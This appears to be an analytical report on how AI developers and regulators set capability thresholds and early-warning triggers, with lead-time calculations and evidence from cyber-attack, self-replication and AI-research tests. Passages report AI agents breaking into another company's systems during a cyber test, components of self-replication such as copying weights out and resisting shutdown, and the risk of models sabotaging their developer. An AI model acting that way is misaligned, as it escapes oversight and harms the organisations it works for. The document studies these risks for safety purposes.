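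On 19 October, Anthropic removed from the roadmap a completed goal on testing its own safeguards. A month later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had activated part of the policy. This is thin evidence, because an AI system wrote the article from the newspaper's headline and opening lines.

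Other schemes set a separate, lower threshold. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to signal that a critical level may be near. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a framework with two lines for each risk: a yellow line that serves as an early warning indicator and a red line that marks what they consider intolerable. A developer can deploy a model below the yellow line with routine precautions. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled access. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

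When the laboratory applied the scheme to recent models that summer, it placed none above a red line and most in the yellow zone for persuasion. It could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

METR's template for companies behind the frontier divides the approach into more steps. A developer starts with a general capability threshold, then checks "pre-hazard" thresholds, and only then has to deal with hazardous capabilities themselves. Smaller companies could find this useful because the early checks require few resources. The template is also the closest to the staged sequence described in earlier sections, although METR calls many of the details placeholders.

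OpenAI has treated models as having High capability without definitive evidence, because it could not rule this out. This creates a trigger below the danger threshold without anyone having to choose a number. The trigger is further below the threshold when tests are vague, because the company can then rule out High capability for fewer models.

This is a sensible default, but the framework does not specify how confident a reviewer must be to rule out a danger. A cautious reviewer might want to be 99 per cent sure, and a hurried one 80 per cent. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being High, the cautious reviewer would add safeguards and the hurried one would release it without them, and both could say they had followed the policy.

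### Who judges the evidence

OpenAI's framework begins with automated tests, each with an indicator score set in advance. A score above it suggests that the model may have reached a capability level and usually leads to "deep dives", such as attacks on the model by human experts or uplift studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

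OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds checkpoints to this. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. At each stage, staff assess whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for what the model can do and has access to. The post says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear when either must be involved.

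SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, graded 12 frameworks in December 2025 for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

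Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which is a particular problem for a warning system. If each company compares its new model with what others have already released, every release makes the next one look less dangerous, and the whole industry can pass a danger threshold without any single model appearing to add much risk. OpenAI avoids this in biology by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

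### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which sets binding duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The code's safety chapter covers four such risks: cyber attack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

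For each of these risks, a developer that signs should define risk tiers by the model's capabilities. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one has to be a tier the model has not reached yet. The developer also needs a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer can use another criterion but must justify it.

The code also requires developers to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must give the forecast as a range of dates or a set of probabilities and state their assumptions. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to requiring a lead time. Regulators could also score these forecasts later, as the Early Warning Project did with its forecasts of mass killing.

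How demanding this is depends on what the EU's AI Office accepts. METR (2025) offers a template, based mainly on the code, with a fill-in section on risk tiers. METR warns that the text may not fully comply and says it does not believe the text reduces risks to acceptable levels. In a related sample, METR defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards, which is circular until a company adds specific capabilities.

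California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less prescriptive. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The thresholds can have several tiers but don't have to, and the law doesn't require forecasts. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center adopted the same figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack.

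These figures are far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law and still fall short of OpenAI's High level. But the law doesn't specify which capability would lead to 51 deaths, so it leaves the hard part of setting a threshold to the developer. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to a million dollars, although the SaferAI study notes that what legally counts as a violation is unclear. This gives companies a reason to write vague triggers, since precise ones are easier to violate.

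New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's model, and developers will also write their own thresholds.

Besides the Shanghai laboratory's scheme, China has a national framework, which is guidance rather than law. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes an appendix of principles for grading AI risks. Its preface calls for vigilance about whether self-improving AI will develop faster than people can foresee or control.

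### A common hazard scale

Under all these rules, companies write their own scales. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have the government write them instead. The document doesn't identify its author or issuing body, but it reads like a politician's policy plan, with appeals to courage and to the safety of the American people.

The proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models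 and premises, and check the safeguards during model development.

The paper compares its scale to the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and to biosafety levels. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much of each radioactive material a site holds, so an inspector can classify a building from its inventory. Biosafety levels depend on expert judgement of how infectious and deadly an organism is, and on the work planned with it. AI is closer to biosafety levels, because nobody can add up a model's dangerous capabilities from an inventory.

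Timing is also a problem. A laboratory normally knows which virus it will receive and can build the right facility first, whereas a developer discovers many of a model's capabilities only after training it. A scale that classifies finished models would help people decide how well to guard them, but not anticipate what was coming next. For that it would need triggers below each level, which the proposal doesn't mention. The proposal also doesn't specify how many levels there should be or what a model would have to do to reach them. Six months is a short time to settle questions that companies have been working on since 2023.

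The proposal's best argument is that a company that sets its own thresholds can also move them, and it loses money when a model crosses one. Some developers accept part of this argument. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with mandatory safety thresholds and independent tests that would allow the government to block an unsafe model. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he also suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Such a wait would guarantee some time to respond even if no indicator had been triggered.

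Public authorities may not be ready to set these levels. The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds in advance wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. But it found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance than at setting up institutions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework contained levels that require action.

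| Scheme | Levels | Trigger below the danger threshold? | Numerical? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | ASL-1 to ASL-3, with higher ones to follow | Yes, a sixfold compute buffer | Test interval and buffer only | The company |
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons; a speed-up test for AI research | Indirectly, as CB-1 should come before CB-2 | The twofold speed-up | The company, with some outside review |
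| OpenAI, 2025 | High and Critical | In effect, through indicator scores and "cannot rule out" | The fivefold speed-up; indicator scores are not in the framework | Leadership, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | One or two critical levels for each risk | Yes, alert thresholds | Not in the published levels | The company |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Three zones divided by two lines | Yes, yellow lines | Not in the general definitions | The developer |
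| EU code | The developer chooses, with at least one tier not yet reached | A safety margin | Tiers must be measurable | The developer, supervised by the AI Office |
| California and New York | The developer chooses | Not required | Only the definition of harm | The developer |
| US hazard-scale proposal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Federal agencies and examiners |

### Numbers or judgement?

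The SaferAI study assesses the frameworks against a strict standard that most entries in the table's "numerical" column could not meet. Its criteria are based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company should first state the risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then needs a measurable indicator of danger, a measurable indicator of how well its safeguards work, and a rule that if the first reaches a given value, the second must reach another.

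Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups a year try to use a model for a serious attack, and that each would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding with its help. Without safeguards, there would be one successful attack a year on average. If the company will accept only one every thousand years, its safeguards must stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts. If there are 200 groups, the safeguards must stop 99.99 per cent. Testers can estimate the 5 per cent chance of success, and they can attack the safeguards to measure how often the safeguards fail, but they cannot determine the number of groups by testing the model.

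All 12 companies fell far short of this standard, scoring below 25 per cent for defining the risk they would accept. The study found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers indicators and thresholds, was 17 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 39 per cent in this area, the lowest of the four areas, compared with 75 per cent in governance. This suggests that the difficulty with thresholds is partly scientific, whereas companies could improve their governance by copying each other.

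Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The scores measure what companies promise in the documents, not what they do. The criteria come from a framework by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and colleagues. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite.

Developers reply that a numerical threshold is only as reliable as the test it is based on. A score of 60 per cent on a biology exam is easy to verify, but it may not show whether a model can help someone to grow a pathogen. A fixed trigger based on that exam would force a company to act on a meaningless score, or allow it not to act when the exam had missed a dangerous skill. The study accepts part of this argument, saying that discretion "may be pragmatic given technical uncertainty".

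Anthropic's staff found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and their assessments became more subjective than the company wanted. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would sabotage the company's work. That was a reasonable response to a poor test, but it also shows how a threshold can constrain a company less as models approach it, because the evidence is then hardest to interpret and the company has the most to lose from an unfavourable result.

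Hospitals combine fixed scores with expert judgment. A nurse must call the medical team when a patient scores 5 on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), but the score doesn't determine the treatment. An AI developer could publish the scores at which it must run deeper tests and inform a regulator, while leaving the verdict on the model to experts. OpenAI already uses its indicator scores somewhat like this internally. If it published those scores in advance, outsiders could at least check that it had taken the required steps.

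## How much warning time can a precursor give?

How much warning a trigger gives depends mainly on how far below the danger threshold it sits and how fast models improve.

### The arithmetic of lead time

The calculation needs a measure that grows at a fairly steady rate. METR's time horizon is the usual choice, because it has tended to double at regular intervals. The formula is then

usable lead time = (number of doublings × doubling time) − testing interval − analysis time

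The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the danger threshold to the trigger. The formula subtracts the testing interval because models might reach the trigger the day after a test, and nobody would notice until the next one.

Suppose a developer sets its trigger at a time horizon of 2 hours, meaning that a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The danger threshold is 16 hours, three doublings away. If each doubling takes 4 months, models reach the danger threshold 12 months after the trigger. But the developer tests only every 3 months and needs another month to analyse the results, so it can count on only 8 months of warning. If its safeguards take 9 months to put in place, they could be a month late.

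Other doubling times give very different answers:

| Doubling time | Time for three doublings | Usable lead time | Against 9 months for safeguards | Highest trigger that would leave 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.8 months | 4.8 months | About 4 months late | 44 minutes |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months | 1 month late | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 7 months | 21 months | 17 months | 8 months to spare | 4 hours 25 minutes |

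If each doubling takes 89 days, all three take less than 9 months, so even continuous testing with instant results would not give enough warning. The developer would have to lower the trigger, which means more false alarms, or start work on safeguards before the trigger is reached.

These are worst cases. If models are equally likely to reach the trigger at any point between two tests, the average delay is half the testing interval. With four-month doublings, the average lead time is then 9.5 months, and the safeguards are ready in time in two out of three cases. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad it would be for the safeguards to be late.

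### How fast time horizons have doubled

All three doubling times in the table have some support. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170, and the estimated doubling time depends heavily on which models the trend line includes.

| Models released since | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using the older estimates for models before 2023) |
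| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 by 20 days, which would shorten the lead time in the example by two months. The newer tasks gave lower estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and higher ones for recent models such as GPT-5, so the trend line became steeper.

METR's estimate of 131 days, the closest to the four months in the example, has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. With that interval, the formula gives a lead time of six and a half to twelve months. The safeguards could therefore be more than two months late or almost three months early.

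The growth rate has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error affects every model equally, the number of doublings between two measured horizons stays the same. The error matters more when the danger threshold comes from another source, such as experts who judge that an attack would take a professional 16 hours. A factor of 2.3 would then change the estimated warning time by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months in the example.

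Forecasts can go wrong quickly even when the trend is sound. In mid-January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, and Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A developer with a trigger at 5 hours and a danger threshold at 24 would have expected most of a year between them, but more than half of the doublings would have happened before its first quarterly test. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But that interval includes 24 hours, so testers could not have ruled out that the model was already past the danger threshold.

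The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant between the trigger and the danger, but AI research done by AI could shorten it. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's best guess was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. If horizon growth sped up by the same factors just after the trigger, the 8 months in the example would shrink to about 5 months at 1.3 times, about 2 months at twice the speed, and zero at 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

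Growth could also slow down. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning is that developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and that this share can't keep rising at the same rate. A developer that sets a trigger today doesn't know which forecast is right, but it is safer to plan for the faster one, because if growth turns out slower, the developer has only built its safeguards too soon.

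Doublings may not all be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises fairly evenly outside that range. A trigger at 3 minutes and a danger threshold at 24 minutes would also be three doublings apart, but models might get from one to the other much faster than from 2 hours to 16 hours.

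### Why a time horizon is only a stand-in for danger

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its figures on over a hundred software tasks. A 16-hour horizon therefore gives no direct evidence about whether a model can grow a pathogen or manipulate voters. Someone who uses it to time a warning about those dangers is assuming that these abilities improve along with software skills.

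Even for cyber attack, the benchmark tasks only loosely match the real threat. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks involve no other agents and few penalize mistakes. In a real attack, defenders respond, and one careless command can give the intruder away. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will pose severe risks. That goes too far, because a long attack requires sustained work at a computer, and the horizon shows that models are getting better at it. But nobody has shown that any particular horizon, whether 16 hours or 160, is where severe harm becomes possible.

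Benchmarks can greatly overstate what models achieve on real tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with those achieved on real tasks inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts the real-task horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projections were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the danger depended on the real-task horizon and both horizons doubled every four months, a warning based on the benchmark would come about 20 months earlier than the formula suggests. Naam also finds that the real-task horizon has been growing more slowly than the projections, which would further lengthen the time between the warning and the danger.

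That is a good reason to expect more time than the formula gives, but it depends on using the 80 per cent success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents' success on the longer tasks therefore passed 23 per cent, the starting rate for the shorter ones, in less than seven months. At that low success rate, the length of task they could manage had doubled. An attacker who can try many targets and ignore the failures may need only a low success rate, so this faster growth is probably more relevant to misuse, and the slower growth at 80 per cent to whether a company can hand over its research.

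Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. A single figure for task length does not show these differences, and a dangerous capability may depend on a skill far above or below the average.

### When the warning and the danger arrive together

The example so far assumes a gap between precursor and danger, and that somebody will test a model during that gap. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that neither is certain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI. They describe two ways a precursor can fail.

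A precursor can fail to give warning in time if models can cross the gap between the trigger and the danger threshold in less than the testing interval. If the developer in the example moves its trigger from 2 hours to 8 to avoid false alarms, the danger threshold is only one doubling away. At 89 days per doubling, models could go from just below the trigger to the danger threshold between two quarterly tests, and the first warning would come too late.

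Time horizons also rise in jumps, when a company finishes a new model. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, though he cautions that part of the difference may be statistical noise. If such jumps are real, the first model to reach a trigger set one doubling below the dangerous level might already be dangerous.

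The other failure, which is harder to fix, can occur when the precursor and the dangerous capability have a common cause and appear at once. Suppose a new training method greatly improves a model's memory during long tasks. In the same training run, the model might learn both to chain several steps of an attack and to take over a whole network. The developer would have been right to consider the first skill simpler, but detecting it would give no advance warning of the second.

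A better way of using an existing model can have the same effect. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's memory. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The model had no further training between the two results, so a developer who tested only after each increase in computing power would have had no reason to test again.

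If the gap is too small, the developer can test more often or lower the trigger, and the formula shows by how much. Neither helps if the two capabilities arrive together. Safety then depends on whether the developer can still act after finding the danger. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it often can when the danger is misuse, because good tests of a finished model would reveal the problem before release, provided nobody has already stolen the model. But if the danger is that a model acts against its developer, training it and using it inside the company may already be unsafe, and a test at the end of training comes too late.

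They describe possible failures and don't count real ones, so their argument shows that a precursor can't guarantee a warning, but not how often precursors fail. They reasonably conclude that tests can mark the latest point at which people must act, but should not be the only trigger for action.

### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

How often a warning sign appears at the same time as the danger depends partly on whether capabilities develop gradually, which AI researchers have disputed since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., June 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences. In the 2022 paper's main test, a model saw a few worked examples and then had to solve a new problem. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain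 size, and much better than chance well above it. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a sum with a ten-digit answer might be marked correct only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 70 to 90 to 97 per cent, its score on the whole answer goes from 3 to 35 to 74 per cent. A researcher who counted correct digits would have seen the underlying skill improving gradually before the score jumped.

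The same multiplication makes the five-step attack on a power company seem to become possible suddenly, so both sides can be right. Schaeffer and his co-authors give forecasters reason for hope, because a finer measure may show steady progress where a pass-or-fail test shows none. But an attack on a power grid either succeeds or fails, so for the people at risk the jump from 3 to 74 per cent is real. The smooth curve helps them only if someone chose the right component skills and measured them beforehand.

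Later researchers have tried to make predictions from smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong gave small models extra training on a task, which makes success first appear at a smaller model size. From the amount of this shift, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would succeed without the extra training. That range is smaller than the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy, and the tasks were standard language benchmarks.

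Chance can also affect whether and when a model learns a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of public language models with saved copies from throughout their training. It compares ten versions of each size that differ only in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by giving 9 after seeing 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Among the smallest models, some versions learned this and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), all ten learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average. A developer who relied on one small trial model could therefore conclude that a skill was out of reach when another random start would have produced it.

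Another approach is to watch for signs during the training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the hope that future research might link kinds of capability to the levels of loss (a model's error in predicting text) at which they appear. Developers already record the loss, so they could then prepare when it neared one of those levels.

### A forecast tested on small models

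The most careful test of such a warning is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a July 2026 preprint by Gunner Levi Howe. He chose a skill that researchers already understand. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model with induction heads can predict that "B" comes next. This requires knowing which word came before each earlier word. A simpler part of the network, the previous-token head, supplies that information, and Howe used its formation as the precursor.

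He trained 30 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on an invented language, with identical settings but different random starts. The skill appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The precursor came first in every run, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of training. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean the runs reached the precursor and the skill in exactly the same order.

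For comparison, Howe also set an alarm on the loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. Its rank correlation was just as high, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the alarm came after the skill appeared. A falling loss could confirm that the skill was arriving but hardly predict it. In general, an indicator can have a high correlation and still leave no time to act.

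Howe also counted false alarms in runs where he had made the skill impossible to learn. Ten models trained on text with no repetition, so they had nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. The precursor raised no alarm in any of them. He then tested the rule on new settings without adjusting it further. The skill appeared within the predicted range in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new language of the same kind.

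Howe then designed a second language to make his rule fail. In the first language, the previous word was useful only for copying repeated text, but in the second it also helped predict the next word directly, so training favored the precursor even in models that could not learn to copy. He trained 10 models on the second language with copying blocked, and the precursor raised a false alarm in all 10.

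He fixed this by requiring both the precursor inside the network and some early improvement in copying at the same check. Together, the two signals raised no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and preceded the skill in the unblocked runs by a median of 1,900 steps. The early improvement would not have worked alone, because it briefly gave a false signal in 2 of the 10 unblocked runs. Across all the experiments, the properly built alarm stayed silent in all 33 blocked runs. That is a good record, but it is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent.

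The trap probably resembles real AI development more than the first language does. Writing code and operating a network are precursors to cyberattacks but also useful for ordinary work, so developers will train models to do them whether or not a dangerous capability follows. Howe's evidence suggests that such an indicator needs a second one that responds more directly to the danger.

The lead time was also short relative to the training needed to reach the skill. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, the gap between precursor and skill more than doubled, but the alarm still came roughly 84 per cent of the way to the skill. If the same proportion held in a large training run and a dangerous skill emerged on day 100, the alarm would come around day 84. That would leave about 16 days, which is enough to pause the run and test the model but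 far too little to build safeguards that take 9 months.

There is little reason yet to expect the same proportion at that scale. One person did the work on a single graphics card, using transformers with two layers. He published his predictions before running the tests, but in his own repository rather than an independent registry. He also found that the precursor appeared before the skill in public models of up to about a billion parameters, but those are still tiny by current standards, and one run per setting was too few to test his timing rule.

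Howe ran separate experiments on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its examples suddenly learns the general rule. An alarm tuned to avoid false alarms under one training method gave warning well in advance under that method but failed when he changed it. This suggests a further problem, because AI developers change their training methods from one model to the next.

Above all, he knew which part of the network to watch, and nobody yet knows that for the ability to plan a cyber attack or help make a pathogen.

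## Did the precursors come first in cyber attack, self-replication and automated AI research?

For most dangerous capabilities, nobody can yet watch a precursor form inside a model, so the practical way to test a staged sequence is to check whether its outward signs appeared in the expected order. Only cyber attack, self-replication and automated AI research have enough dated results for this test. A match is stronger evidence if someone wrote the sequence down before the results came in, because anyone can arrange past events into stages. The length of each stage also matters.

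### Cyber attack

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues divided skill at cyber attack into a sequence of finding flaws, exploiting them, and making good decisions inside a network. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023, orders its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows models moving up from apprentice-level tasks to expert-level ones. This progression was not guaranteed, because tasks that are hard for people are sometimes easy for computers. It is weaker evidence on the more specific claim in the 2023 sequence, that models learn to find flaws before they can exploit them.

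The pace was much harder to predict than the order. The Institute first estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, newer models had lowered the estimate to under five months by February 2026, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. A developer that set its trigger three doublings below a danger threshold would have expected 24 months of warning but got fewer than 15.

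The Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network shows the last stages in more detail. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Within a few months, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and later testing produced 6 complete runs out of 10.

Partial success did come first, but an average of 16 steps out of 32 was closer to completing the task than it appeared. If every step is equally hard and the first failure ends the run, a model that averages 16 steps succeeds at each step about 95.3 per cent of the time and should finish about one run in five. Finishing 3 runs in 10 would take a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would take 98.4 per cent. In reality, some steps are harder than others. A model that gets stuck at the same step every time could average 16 steps without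 ever finishing, and the next model might need to get past only that step to finish. A developer who wants to use such a test as a trigger should look at where each run stopped as well as the average.

Ten runs is also a small sample. Two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. The runs do show that a model completed the attack.

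Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the Institute tested the model under controlled conditions and gave it explicit instructions and access. A real intruder would therefore have more to do. But the model also did better with more computing resources, so an attacker with a bigger budget might get further than the testers did.

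OpenAI's own ratings give a second series of dates. The company published its current definitions of High and Critical in April 2025, ten months before it first treated a model as High in cyber, so here it clearly defined the sequence before the events.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|
| 5 February | First model treated as High, as a precaution |
| 9 July | All three GPT-5.6 models treated as High |
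| 7 August | Company "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra, a model still in development |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra released, with a Critical rating |
| 17 November | Both GPT-6.2 models rated Critical |

The July entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards. In the August statement, quoted by Nairametrics, OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed within four weeks.

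High therefore came about seven months before Critical. If safeguards take nine months, as in the earlier example, a developer that started work on the day of the first High rating would have finished about two months late. One that waited for the August statement would have had less than a month, which is enough time to restrict access to a model and tighten its security, but not to build many new safeguards.

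These intervals are approximate, because a rating shows when the company made a judgement, and the model may already have had the capability for some time. The first High rating was a precaution, so it may have come before the model had the capability. In July 2026, when OpenAI rated its newest released models High, its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. An outsider relying on the published ratings would have learned about the Critical rating a few weeks later.

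### Self-replication

A model that replicates itself has to do several different things. RepliBench, a set of tests that researchers at the Institute published in April 2025, divides them into four parts:

- getting money and computing power;
- copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems;
- starting the copy on new machines;
- keeping it running there for a long time.

The tests contain 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the groups, or 9 if only the hardest version of each task counted. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on 7 per cent of its attempts will score about 50 per cent on that measure. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a task such as renting a server, where a model can try the next provider, but less so for stealing weights,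 where one failed attempt might alert the developer.

Models didn't learn the four parts in their logical order, which starts with obtaining machines because a copy can't run without them. They could already rent computers from cloud companies, copy weights past simple security and write programs that spread themselves. But they struggled with some providers' identity checks, which belong to the first part, and with keeping copies running, which is the last. Anyone who had waited for mastery of the first part before testing the third would have missed what models could already do.

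Success rates in the Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. The Institute cautioned that these results don't show that a model could replicate itself under real-world conditions. A model with a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the four parts would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time if the parts were independent, and real companies would also be trying to stop it.

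When models reached this capability depends heavily on how it is defined. In December 2024, four months before RepliBench appeared, Xudong Pan, Min Yang and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two openly available models a set of tools and asked each to make a working copy of itself. One succeeded in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten. But the models' files were already on the machine, so the models didn't have to steal them, pay a bill or pass an identity check. RepliBench's researchers, who tested for those things too, concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. Both groups could be right about what they measured, but a government with a red line against "self-replication" would have considered it crossed only under the first definition.

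Of the three, self-replication offers the least complete check on whether the precursors came first. Component scores rose well before anyone could claim the full capability, as precursors should. But laboratory tests can't show when models reach the final stage, in which a copy survives outside the lab while people try to shut it down, so the interval between high component scores and real replication is unknown.

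### Automated AI research

The worry about automated AI research is a feedback loop, in which more capable AI does more of the research and the research produces more capable AI. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that OpenAI described such a loop in its safety framework as early as 2023. People expect AI first to help with code, then to do most of the research under supervision, and finally to develop its successors with no human involvement, a stage usually called recursive self-improvement.

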